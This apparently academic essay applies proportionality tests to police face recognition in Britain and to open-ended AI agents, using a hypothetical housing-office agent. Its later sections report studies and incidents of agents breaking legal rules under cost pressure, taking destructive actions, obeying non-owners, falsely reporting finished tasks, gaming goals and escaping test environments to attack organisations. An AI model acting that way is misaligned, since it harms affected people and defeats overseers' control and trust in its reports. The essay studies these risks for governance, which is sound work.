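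The main fault was in the legal basis. The force's documents left individual officers to decide whom to look for and where. Watchlists could include "persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to the police. On location, the force had written only that it had used the cameras at all sorts of events, from concerts to indoor arenas, which placed no limit on future use. The judges noted that the rules did not require officers to have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be at the chosen location.

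The force had also written a data protection impact assessment, which the judges found defective. They rejected some of the criticisms because the document did discuss privacy and made it obvious that the cameras would scan large numbers of people. But the force had wrongly assumed that the scanning would not infringe the right to privacy, so it had not considered the risks of giving officers so much discretion. The judges corrected that legal assumption without changing the force's own weighing.

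Bridges's other successful ground concerned equality. British public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and the force had not done enough to find out whether its software misidentified women or people from ethnic minorities more often. The lower court had been reassured that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The appeal judges did not think this check satisfied the duty, because people also make mistakes when they compare faces. An official in Britain who cites human review as a reason not to test software for bias would therefore have a weak case, even if the rest of the proportionality assessment favours the deployment.

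### Whether numbers count

The appeal judges had already found no adequate legal basis for the cameras, so they did not need to consider proportionality, but they did so because they had heard full argument. They used the four questions from *Bank Mellat*, and only the last, on fair balance, was in dispute. The lower court had found the balance fair because the police had used the cameras openly and briefly, the first deployment had led to two arrests, and the software had discarded Bridges's data almost at once without showing it to anyone.

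Bridges's lawyers argued that the judges should have counted everyone whose face the cameras scanned. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It said that the effect on each of those people was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and that balancing was "not a question of simple multiplication", so a very slight impact does not carry more weight when other people suffer it too.

There is some sense in this, because if trivial harms added up without limit, a large enough crowd of mildly annoyed people would outweigh one person's life. But the judges counted the two sides differently, setting the whole community's interest in arrests against the privacy of one man. An assessor who considered a single passer-by throughout would also have to ask how much that passer-by gains from the arrests, which might also be very little.

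Some harms also exist only at the group level. Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, stayed away from a demonstration at the King's Coronation because the police had announced that they would use face recognition there. One absence hardly affects a demonstration, but if a third of the people who planned to come stay home, the demonstration itself changes, and assessing each person's loss separately would miss that.

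The judges made these comments in passing, and they accepted that a court might weigh the effect on everybody in a challenge to a general policy or a statute. Germany's constitutional court has long treated surveillance as more serious when it affects more uninvolved people. An official who applied both courts' case law to the same cameras would therefore get conflicting guidance on whether an obvious fact, the number of people affected, should count.

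### An assessment before every deployment

In February 2024, face recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. The officers doubted the match but kept questioning Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Carlo sued. The Metropolitan Police then reviewed their policy, replaced it in September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants redirected their challenge to the new version.

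The new policy allows live face recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is nearby. It lists who may go on each kind of watchlist. The officer who wants to use the cameras applies in writing, and an authorising officer works through a three-stage proportionality test.

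At the first stage, the authorising officer must be satisfied from crime data, intelligence or operational experience that the deployment is likely to achieve a policing objective. At the second, the officer considers less intrusive methods and must refuse the application if one of them would achieve the objective. At the third, the officer asks whether the deployment strikes a fair balance. Under the policy, the more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. This resembles the argument the Court of Appeal rejected in Bridges's case. Holgate and Farbey cite both the policy and that ruling without suggesting that they conflict, perhaps because a police force is always free to be stricter with itself than a court would be.

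The policy also lets a commander stop a deployment at any time and requires staff to keep logs. A trained officer must evaluate each alert, and an alert alone should not be enough for an arrest. The judgment gives rare data on how this check performs. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025 the system raised 12 false alerts, and in four of them officers never approached the person. In the other eight, the person presumably learned of the mistake through an encounter with the police. Twelve cases are too few to show how often officers catch false alerts, and the policy expects officers to speak to most people who trigger an alert, so part of the check happens in that conversation. But an assessor deciding how much credit to give the check should consider that officers may catch a mistake only after stopping the wrong person.

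### What the High Court did not examine

Thompson and Carlo argued only that the policy was too vague to count as law and did not challenge its proportionality. The judges stressed that these are separate questions. On 21 April 2026 the court dismissed the claim, finding that the rules on why, whom and where fitted together and that the compulsory proportionality assessment was a real safeguard against arbitrary decisions.

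The claimants' lawyers had objected that this assessment merely restated the law and told officers to follow it. The judges disagreed, because the policy gives practical guidance, for instance on clinics, schools and protests. They had seen only a blank copy of the form that officers fill in. The judgment is good evidence that the Metropolitan Police have a sensible procedure, but almost no evidence of how officers use it.

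Watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names, and some lists for different places were exactly the same size. The judges accepted that officers may have used the same list twice, but could not decide whether this was lawful because the claimants had not pleaded the point. If officers assess each deployment on its own facts, identical lists of many thousands of people in different parts of London would need some explanation, which suggests that an inspector should look into this.

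The judges also refused to admit expert reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research. Utley had estimated that the policy's definition of a crime hotspot, together with the access routes around it, would let police put cameras in 85 per cent of London. After criticism from the police, he counted only roads and paths and got 62 per cent. In the police's own model, 25 per cent of London lay in crime hotspots and 7.6 per cent was in parts of those hotspots where cameras could stand. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes Utley's reports as about "geographical reach or effectiveness", and the judges held that neither bore on whether the policy was clear enough. They added that the effectiveness of this style of policing was not a question for the court.

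The ruling was fair on the claim before the court. After two court cases, though, nobody outside the police has the job of deciding whether the cameras achieve enough to justify scanning the crowd. In a statement after the ruling, the Metropolitan Police claimed it confirmed they were using the technology responsibly and with care. That goes further than the judgment, in which the court expressly declined to consider the merits. William Page, a legal academic writing for Inforrm, points out that the court never considered whether the use was necessary and declined to speculate about permanent cameras. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for the appeal.

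### Two readings of the Croydon pilot

The first static cameras went up in Croydon, south London. The Metropolitan Police ran 24 operations there between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past, officers made 173 arrests, and one false alert led to a brief conversation. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), those arrested included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault, and the police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the year before.

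Two conscientious officials could each apply Alexy's weight formula to these figures. The first might think that a momentary scan followed by deletion is a light intrusion, that catching people wanted for rape is a serious gain, and that the 173 arrests are on record.

The second official starts from the same numbers. The cameras checked about 2,700 faces for every arrest, in a town centre that many residents can't avoid, which seems at least a moderate intrusion. The arrests varied in importance, and according to the Metropolitan Police, 37 were for breaching court conditions. Nobody knows how many suspects the police would have found anyway by knocking on their doors. The fall in crime is measured against the previous year, so it could also reflect other police work or a wider trend.

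| Entry in the formula | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion on passers-by | Light (1) | Moderate (2) |
| Importance of the gain | Serious (4) | Moderate (2) |
| Reliability of the evidence for the gain | Reliable (1) | Plausible (1/2) |
| Result | 1/4: the cameras may stay | 2: the cameras must go |

The officials are only one grade apart on each entry, and neither has made an obvious mistake. Their final results differ by a factor of eight because the formula multiplies these differences. If the second official had graded only one entry differently from the first, both would have approved the cameras.

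Even a correct match can be counted as a benefit or a cost. The Home Office reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven who had breached their restrictions. An assessor might treat the other 79 stops as useful supervision of dangerous people, or as interruptions of people who, as far as anyone could tell, were obeying the law.

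Assessors can at least argue about the Croydon results. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent about £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Use of the technology still expanded. A supporter could say that stations differ from hotspots or that the cameras deterred crime, and the Court of Appeal in Bridges's case thought that a deployment's anticipated benefits might well count alongside its results. Relying on anticipated benefits is reasonable before a trial, but if officials may still do so after half a million scans without a direct arrest, no result could make a deployment fail the suitability step.

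### Who writes the assessments and who reads them

Most organisations that use AI on people in Europe must assess that use in writing, or soon will have to. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, whoever controls the processing of personal data must carry out a data protection impact assessment when the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Large-scale monitoring of public places always requires one. The assessment must cover the necessity and proportionality of the processing, the risks and the safeguards. The organisation's data protection officer, if it has one, advises on the assessment. The organisation must tell the regulator before processing starts only if it judges that a high risk would remain after the safeguards. British police have a similar duty under domestic law.

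Article 27 of the EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems. Public bodies must write one, and so must private firms that provide public services, lenders that score people's credit, and life and health insurers that use AI to set prices. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the risks, the human oversight, and what they will do if things go wrong. They do not have to describe the expected benefit or any milder alternative. An official in the invented benefits office could therefore fill in every heading correctly without asking whether scoring the claimants was justified. The duty is now due to apply from December 2027.

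The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, adopted an assessment method called HUDERIA in 2024. Assessors first study the context and decide whether the system needs a full assessment. They consult the people it may affect, grade the possible harms, and plan how to reduce them, and they repeat the exercise as the system changes. The grades depend on how serious a harm is, how many people it affects, whether it is reversible, and how likely it is. Officers following the Metropolitan Police policy in London also consider how many people are affected. HUDERIA is guidance, and each government decides whether to require its use.

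| Assessment | Who writes it | Does it weigh benefit against harm? | Who checks it | What the public must be able to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | The organisation that controls the data | Yes | The regulator beforehand, if a high risk remains | Nothing |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The deployer | Not expressly | A market surveillance authority receives the results | A summary from public bodies, but not from police, migration or border authorities |
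| HUDERIA | Whoever the government or organisation chooses | Mainly grades harm | Each government decides | Each government decides |
| Metropolitan Police authorisation | Police officers | Yes, in three stages | Senior officers in the same force | The policy and its impact assessments; the policy's publication clause does not mention completed forms |

In every row, the organisation that wants to use the system writes the assessment or may do so. EU law makes an exception for live face recognition, the technology used in London. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, police may use it in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim or someone suspected of a listed serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must normally agree beforehand that the particular use is necessary and proportionate. A general watchlist at a shoplifting hotspot would not qualify. The EU's legislators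 therefore did much of the weighing themselves and left the rest to a judge or independent authority, whereas in London the police do nearly all of it.

Regulators in different countries sometimes reach the same conclusion about similar deployments. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality whose school had used face recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. In February 2024 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to check when staff at its leisure centres came and went. Serco had not shown why it couldn't use identity cards or fobs. Both regulators found that the use went further than its purpose required. Attendance is an easy case because a cheap alternative works equally well, so nobody has to weigh privacy against punctuality. Predictions of how regulators will decide are likely to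 be good when necessity settles the matter, and much worse when the decision depends on balancing.

### Changing one grade

In the example of the invented benefits office, suppose two officials accept all the earlier grades except the one for how reliable the evidence of benefit is. The first says the evidence is reliable (1) because investigators have confirmed all 500 cases of fraud or error. The second replies that tip-offs and random checks might have found many of the 500 anyway, so the extra benefit of the scoring is only plausible (1/2).

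| Oversight | Reliability 1 | Reliability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or audits only | 4/2 = 2: stop | 4/1 = 4: stop |
| Caseworker reads every flag | 2/2 = 1: may run | 2/1 = 2: stop |
| Full review, notice and explanation | 1/2: may run | 1/1 = 1: may run |

The first official would find it lawful for an office to rely on its caseworker alone, and the second would find it unlawful, even though the system, staff and claimants are the same.

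Officials could also differ by one grade on the intrusion that remains after review (2 or 4) and on the importance of catching the fraud (2 or 4). With two possible grades for each of three entries, there are eight ways to fill in the fraction for full review, with results from 1/2 to 4. Four of them allow the scoring and four forbid it, so without knowing who will do the grading, the office could only guess whether the scoring would be allowed.

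Suppose the office adds the letters, and officials can disagree about whether the remaining intrusion is light (1) or moderate (2). The same eight combinations give results from 1/4 to 2, and seven of them allow the scoring. Extra oversight therefore protects the office as well as the claimants, because one person's opinion is less likely to decide the result. An organisation that can't predict its assessor's judgement has a good reason to do more than the minimum. In practice, the eight combinations are not equally likely. A clear rule that every flagged claimant gets review and a letter would also produce the same certainty with less paperwork.

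Laboratory evidence also suggests that the result of a proportionality test depends partly on who applies it. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon found that both the facts of a case and participants' own political preferences influenced their judgements of proportionality. Researchers could next give several police forces the same deployment file and compare their answers. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, has found differences between forces simply by watching deployments.

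### Judges are less strict than the textbook

Officials who are unsure how to grade a case could try to predict how a court would rule, but courts apply the test less strictly than its wording suggests. In *Oakes*, the Canadian Supreme Court required laws to limit a right "as little as possible". Later that year, in a case about Sunday shopping, it required only that they limit the right as little as was "reasonably possible". In a study of the first twenty years after *Oakes*, the constitutional lawyer Sujit Choudhry attributes much of the later case law to a practical problem. *Oakes* required solid proof, but governments often have to make policy before such proof exists, so judges had to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

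Petersen compared the constitutional courts of Canada, Germany and South Africa in *Proportionality and Judicial Activism* (2017). He found that the test leaves judges a good deal of discretion, and that all three courts avoid using it aggressively because of their position in relation to parliament and government.

A lenient court's decisions are easier to predict because the state usually wins, but that is little help in deciding how much oversight a system needs. Lenient review also creates a gap when officials assess themselves. An officer may feel free to approve doubtful deployments because a court can always correct a mistake, while the court respects the officer's expertise. In Bridges's appeal, the judges asked only whether the lower court's view of proportionality was wrong, without making a fresh assessment. If the officer and the court each rely on the other, nobody applies the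 strict version of the test.

### What published reasons can do

Defenders of the test would say that this expects too much of it. Doctors and examiners also disagree among themselves, and the usual remedy is to make them write down their reasons and have somebody read them. Written reasons can't make two officials agree about Croydon, but they show that the officials disagree about how many suspects the police would have caught without the cameras, which somebody could investigate.

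The London litigation gives this reply some support, although the claimants lost. After they sued, the police accepted that parts of their old policy were unclear. According to Big Brother Watch, the new policy no longer lets officers list people just for being associates of someone already on a watchlist. The police had also published their definition of a hotspot. Without it, Utley could not have worked out what the definition would permit, and the police would not have answered with a calculation of their own.

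It ended without a result, though, because the only available reviewer was a court that could not consider the point. Publishing an assessment constrains an official's judgement when someone can both read the completed assessment and reject it.

After a consultation that closed in February 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced legislation and an independent body to monitor and enforce standards. The body could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, which in extreme cases could stop the force from using the technology. The new law would require police use of face recognition to be intelligence-led and proportionate, so that officers use it only when they believe that wanted people "could be present". That standard is easy to meet in a city with watchlists of 15,000 names, and it is weaker than the reasonable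 grounds that the Court of Appeal mentioned in 2020. The wording comes from a press release, though, and the bill may be stricter.

Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November. He also asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would be, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

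The new body could answer part of Webster's question at little expense. It could take a sample of completed authorisation forms, remove the decisions, and have officers from another force grade the forms. It could also publish how many applications authorising officers refuse. If they refuse none of several hundred, either applicants are very good at choosing proportionate deployments or the form has become a formality, and the graded sample would help to show which.

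## Where the test fails for open-ended agents

An officer filling in a face recognition form can at least picture the deployment, with its cameras in a known street and its list of faces. An assessor has much less to work with when the system is an open-ended agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as breaking a goal into smaller tasks, using outside tools such as databases and email, acting without approval for each step, and adjusting their plans to the results.

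Suppose a city's housing office has 4,000 unprocessed public housing applications. The manager gives an agent access to the case files, the office's email account and the web, and tells it to cut the backlog. Over a weekend, the agent opens health records that some applicants had sent in to support priority claims, so it can settle those claims. It emails 2,500 employers to ask whether applicants still earn what they declared. It then ranks all 4,000 applicants by how likely they seem to qualify, so staff can begin with the easy files. On Monday the manager finds a ranked list and a short summary.

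To judge whether this was proportionate, an assessor must first decide what to assess. The instruction and the access that came with it existed before anything happened, but the instruction didn't mention health records, employers or ranking. The individual actions are concrete enough to judge, but there were thousands of them and nobody knew beforehand what they would be.

Like open-ended agents, human staff receive broad instructions and choose their own methods, and existing law can accommodate that. But a caseworker who writes to an employer is personally answerable for the letter. She might also write only twenty a day, which gives a colleague time to object after the first few.

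### Permission without known means

A court first checks whether the legal basis is precise enough for people to foresee how the state will treat them. Suppose the housing statute lets the office use applicants' data "to decide applications". An applicant who reads it can expect a caseworker to open her file, but would hardly expect an email to her boss. The Slovak judges held that a law that did not mention risk scoring could not authorise it, and the ranking would probably fail by that standard too.

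Parliament could use broader words and allow "any steps reasonably needed to process applications". That would cover everything the agent did, but applicants would learn nothing from it. The South Wales Police rules had roughly the same fault. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a similar problem among the new risks of agents: organisations may set the purposes for using personal data too broadly, to make room for open-ended tasks.

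Purpose limitation has the same problem. The applicants sent their health records to support a claim for priority. An agent that uses the records only to settle that claim probably stays within the original purpose, but it goes beyond that purpose if it also counts a long illness when it ranks the applicants. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to find out which records influenced the ranking. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), points out that one agent can serve several activities. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, this creates a risk of "purpose drift". For example, the housing office might use the same agent to chase rent arrears next month, with the health records still in its memory.

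Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, think the regulators misdescribe the problem. In their view, an agent's purpose can be too wide only if it was programmed that way, because its instructions and tools set its limits, so if it reads data it didn't need, a developer failed to restrict its access. This is a fair criticism of the housing manager, who could have blocked the agent's access to the health records.

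But restricting access solves only part of the problem. The agent needs the case files and the email account to process applications, and an account that sends appointment letters can also email an employer. Nannini and colleagues cite a security survey which found that current defences don't stop agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold. Osmond and Jego themselves say that a developer cannot foresee an agent's intermediate steps. The manager can therefore decide which systems the agent can use and still not know what it will do inside them.

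### A goal that almost any act serves

Cutting a backlog is a legitimate aim, and a measure needs only to help achieve that aim to pass the suitability step. The health records settle claims for priority, the employers confirm incomes, and the ranking speeds up the easy files, so all three measures pass.

Much worse ideas would pass the test too. Suppose the agent had emailed every applicant and closed the file of anyone who didn't reply within two days. The backlog would have shrunk faster than by any other method, but applicants who were in hospital or had no internet access would have been among those who lost their place. Engineers call this specification gaming: a system meets its goal as written but defeats the intention behind it.

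A judge can rule out the file closures by restating the aim as deciding applications correctly within a reasonable time, since the closures don't contribute to that aim. But the judge would think of restating it only after seeing the closures, and the restated aim still permits the emails to employers.

The breadth of the goal also affects the later steps of the test, because the office can defend every small action by pointing to the importance of housing 4,000 households. Lord Reed's rule that an aim counts only as far as the measure advances it is the right correction, but applying it to 2,500 emails would mean estimating what each one added.

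### No fixed measure to compare

At the necessity step, a court compares the measure with a milder one. It could compare the minister's truck ban with a ban on fewer roads because both bans could be described in advance. The housing manager can make a similar comparison on Monday morning. If most applicants had attached payslips, for example, the agent could have read those instead of writing to employers. On the Friday before, she could compare only instructions because the agent had not yet acted.

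Suppose she had considered a milder instruction, to cut the backlog without contacting anyone outside the office. An agent that can't write to employers might instead search the web for applicants' workplaces and end up reading their social media accounts. The milder instruction would then have been more intrusive. She could try both instructions on old files first, but Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* reports that the Spanish authority is concerned about complex behaviour that nobody can reproduce. A second run might take a different route, so she would learn a range of possible measures from the trial.

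The ICO warns that agents may process more personal information than their instructions or aims require. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the regulator thinks it is harder to establish what data is "necessary" when the scope of an agent's work is uncertain.

The German version of this step makes things worse because it requires a milder alternative to be equally effective. The office can nearly always point to some file on which a missing tool would have helped, so any restriction looks slightly less effective than full access, and the widest access tends to survive. Lord Reed's looser question lets a court refuse the widest access, but the judges would be guessing how much each restriction would slow the work.

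### Harm that nobody can estimate

Balancing requires some idea of who will suffer and how badly. Suppose one applicant in the backlog has left a violent partner, and a close friend of his handles correspondence at her firm. When the agent emails the firm to check her salary, the friend learns that she is looking for a new home. Neither the manager nor the agent knew about the partner or his friend, and an official asked to grade a salary check with an employer would have called the intrusion light.

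If one email in 500 does serious harm of this kind, the office should expect five such cases from 2,500 emails, and the chance of avoiding them all is less than one in a hundred. If the rate is one in 50,000, the chance of at least one case is about one in twenty. The manager has no data to judge which rate is closer to the true one.

The result then depends on who bears the burden of proof, as it did for the benefits office that never counted its wrong visits. Suppose the housing office's benefit is moderate and reliable (2), and the possible harm is serious (4) but merely can't be ruled out (1/4). The result is 1/2, and the agent may run. If the office must prove that the harm won't happen, and can't, the result is 4/2, and the agent must stop.

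Assessing each action separately doesn't help either. One email is a light intrusion (1) with a slight benefit (1). That is a stalemate, which permits the email, and the same reasoning permits all 2,500. The British judges in Bridges's case refused to add up slight effects on different people, but here several effects can fall on the same person. The agent may open an applicant's health record, write to her employer, look her up on the web and rank her, and together these steps produce a profile that no single step would.

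Assessing proportionality afterwards requires a record of what happened. The law firm Osborne Clarke, commenting on the Spanish guidelines, says an organisation will struggle to justify its processing as proportionate if it can't reconstruct where the data went. The record gets harder to follow when one agent passes tasks to others. Nannini and colleagues point out that the international standard on AI impact assessment has no method for identifying the people those tasks affect.

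### Agents that depart from their instructions

The housing agent stayed within its instructions and its access, but an assessor who relies on either as a limit also has to consider agents that exceed it.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested whether agents follow a legal rule in their instructions under ordinary office pressure. They set up twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company and told them to watch costs. A state regulation called for certified suppliers on purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order of toner, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

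When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, most of the models obeyed it every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 per cent compliance, while several other models didn't change. A manager's request to save money, or a colleague's mention of a deadline, also caused large failures. Under identical conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5 per cent for the worst model to 89.5 per cent for the best, and neither standard benchmarks nor the developers' own descriptions of their training predicted which models would do well.

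In 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking, so a reviewer who read the reasoning could have noticed. These were single recommendations by chatbots, and ten of the twelve models were open-weight models that companies might choose for their low cost, so the rates may not carry over to other agents. Still, the experiment shows that the housing office can't count a line such as "comply with data protection law" as a safeguard until it has tested the model it uses.

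Agents with more freedom have done worse things. Nannini and colleagues describe a study in which researchers attacked working agents that had email, persistent memory and direct control of a computer. The agents carried out destructive actions, obeyed people who weren't their owners, and sometimes reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

Agents have also broken through technical barriers. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing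 formal investigations, which could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The AI Act exempts research, so it may not cover these incidents. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned that view. Laboratory incidents are also poor evidence of how often an agent in a housing office would do something similar. But an assessor who grades an agent by the systems it has been given access to assumes that it can't reach any others, and that assumption has failed at two leading companies.

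### What a reviewer can still do

Human review, the usual safeguard for an unpredictable system, is hard to apply to an agent that takes thousands of actions. If the housing agent took 10,000 actions over the weekend, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 333 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work. Requiring the manager to approve every action in advance would hardly reduce that work, and automation bias would probably lead her to start approving actions by habit. If she reviews only the ranked list on Monday, the agent will already have sent the emails.

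Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, use the term "human oversight paradox" for the conflict between legal duties of human control and the autonomy of the systems they cover. Nannini and colleagues treat this conflict as a matter of timing. They argue that when actions are irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, reviewing them afterwards is not enough, and someone must be able to step in beforehand.

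An agent that intrudes more needs better review to justify the intrusion, and is also harder to review. By the earlier arithmetic, an agent with serious intrusion and moderate benefit needs reviewers who prevent at least half of the harm. A Monday review prevents none of the harm from emails that have already gone out. The reviewer also works largely from the agent's own summary, which the study of attacked agents gives her reason to doubt.

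Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis which warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing. They also warn that training may have rewarded a model for evading oversight, in which case instructions alone won't stop it. They therefore want controls outside the model, such as an email connection that can read messages but has no function for sending them.

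### The AI Act and agents that drift

The AI Act sets duties by category, which might avoid the problems of weighing, but it doesn't define agents. Osmond and Jego consider its reliance on the provider's intended purpose a basic flaw, because the Act treats that purpose as fixed while an agent finds new ways to reach its goal as it works.

A general office assistant that summarises meeting notes is subject only to light transparency rules. If the same assistant ranks people for public housing, it is probably a high-risk system. Nannini and colleagues advise the makers of general-purpose agents either to exclude such uses, by contract and by technical means, or to design for the strictest rules they can foresee.

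Under Article 25, a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The housing manager never asked for a ranking, but if a court decided that her broad instruction had changed the system's purpose, her small public office would have the duties of a software company because of work its agent did over a weekend.

Nannini and colleagues reach their firmest conclusion on agents that change after launch. The Act requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. They distinguish three cases:

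- An agent that picks tools from a documented list is behaving as its provider expected, so nothing has changed in the legal sense.
- An agent that keeps learning from the data it handles, in a way that the first assessment didn't cover, may have changed enough to need a new one.
- An agent that finds new ways to combine its tools, or whose growing memory gradually shifts its behaviour, is the hardest case. The change happens bit by bit, and EU product law assumes separate events such as a software update.

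If a provider can't detect that drift, it can't show that the agent still behaves as it did when it was assessed, so it can't meet the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the AI Act.

Nannini and colleagues reached this conclusion in April 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk duties, so it describes a barrier that such agents have yet to face and that no authority has had reason to test. It also applies only to untraceable drift, so a provider that stored regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules might avoid it. But they say nobody has published adequate methods for evaluating drift when several agents work together.

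If this reading is right, the Act is clearer than the proportionality test. The housing office wouldn't have to estimate how much harm its agent might do, because ranking applicants with an agent whose changes nobody can follow would be unlawful whatever the estimate. The Act has no such rule for agents outside the high-risk list.

### Agents that work for private users

Constitutional rights mainly bind the state, so a public housing office has to respect them, but most agents work for companies and private individuals. If a private landlord's agent wrote to the same employers and ranked the same people, in most countries those people could not bring a constitutional complaint against the landlord.

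Courts have partly closed this gap. In 2017 Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer whose private employer had read his messages and dismissed him, won a case at the European Court of Human Rights. He couldn't sue the company there, so he complained that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. The judges listed what national courts should check when employers monitor staff, including whether the employee had notice and whether a less intrusive method was available. The GDPR also binds companies directly, including the credit agency SCHUFA.

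Both routes leave gaps. The AEPD guidelines don't cover people who use agents at home, but note that the rules may still apply to them. If someone asked a personal agent to find out all it could about a new neighbour, the neighbour would have no public body to challenge and might never learn of the search. Nannini and colleagues find a second gap, in product safety. An agent that is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product probably falls outside every EU regime that requires products to be checked beforehand for risk of injury to people. The Cyber Resilience Act may apply, but it covers only cybersecurity.

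Third parties are in the weakest position. A person who receives an agent's email may not know that a machine wrote it, and has no contract with the agent's user. Developers also disclose little about safety. Nannini and colleagues cite an index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 20 per cent of developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10 per cent reported an outside safety evaluation.

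The law normally deals with harm by finding a responsible person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites doubts from a report on multi-agent systems about whether this still works when an agent outlives the person it worked for or has become detached from them.

### One complaint at a time

A court usually needs a claimant who knows that something happened to her. An applicant whose boss mentions the email will know, but one whom the agent ranked 3,900th probably won't. Many of the other harms are too small to be worth a lawsuit. If 2,000 people each suffer ten minutes of embarrassment at work, perhaps none of them will sue.

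A court also rules late, and only on what the agent did in one weekend. By the time it has ruled on the emails to employers, the office may be using a newer model with a different memory, and the agent may be writing to landlords. A ruling against the truck ban binds the minister because the ban is the same every Saturday. An agent can act differently on each run, so a ruling about one run gives much less guidance for the next.

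Some courts review a power before anyone has used it, as the German judges did with Hamburg's law and the French Constitutional Council did with automated decisions. But those judges had a statute that described what officials could do. The housing office could show a court only an instruction to cut the backlog and a list of what the agent could open.

### A strict answer

Supporters of the test can reply that it hasn't failed here. The housing office can't name a legal basis for what its agent did, rule out a milder method or estimate the harm. If the state has to justify an interference, each of those gaps is a reason to refuse.

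The German scale points the same way, because an open-ended search of large amounts of personal data is itself a serious intrusion, and the police may carry one out only to avert an identifiable danger to something like life or liberty. A housing backlog doesn't come close. The office would have to narrow the agent until the intrusion matched the benefit, and the weight formula can show roughly how far, if the benefit is reliable:

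| What the office sets up | Intrusion | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pursues the goal with case files, email and web | Serious (4) | Moderate (2) | 2: stop |
| The same agent, with a full log and a review every Monday | Serious (4) | Moderate (2) | 2: stop |
| Agent reads case files without health records, writes to nobody outside the office and ranks nobody | Moderate (2) | Moderate (2) | 1: may run |
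| Software checks forms for missing documents and drafts reminders for staff to send | Light (1) | Slight (1) | 1: may run |

This is a good reply for the housing office, and it doesn't amount to a ban on every open-ended agent. An agent that plans the office's move to a new building has an equally open goal, but if it can see only floor plans and furniture lists, it hardly affects anyone's privacy.

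However, the office asked how much monitoring and review its agent needed, and the reply answers a different question. For the agent the office had in mind, no amount would be enough. The first two rows of the table have the same result because, in the German judgment, oversight does little to reduce the severity of an intrusion. The test can set the level of oversight again in the last two rows, where an assessor can say in advance roughly what the system will do, but in those rows the office has given up most of what made the agent open-ended.

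Refusing the wider agent can also harm families. If the narrower agent clears a third as many files, some families will spend another winter in temporary accommodation. If the office had to prove the wider agent's benefit before counting it, it would struggle to do so because it has never run that agent.

The scale does allow open-ended agents in grave cases. Suppose a child has disappeared, and the police tell an agent to find her and give it access to hospital records, phone locations and email. Specific facts point to a danger to her life, so the case meets the threshold. The benefit counts as grave and the intrusion as serious, so the formula gives 4/4 and the police may go ahead.

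Somebody then has to decide which of the agent's steps a detective must approve. An email with the child's photograph could reach the person who took her, but a detective who insists on reading every message could delay an urgent search by hours. The German judges' general guidance on oversight doesn't settle which steps need approval, and the judges were thinking of searches that officers start.

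## Attempts to adapt the test to agents

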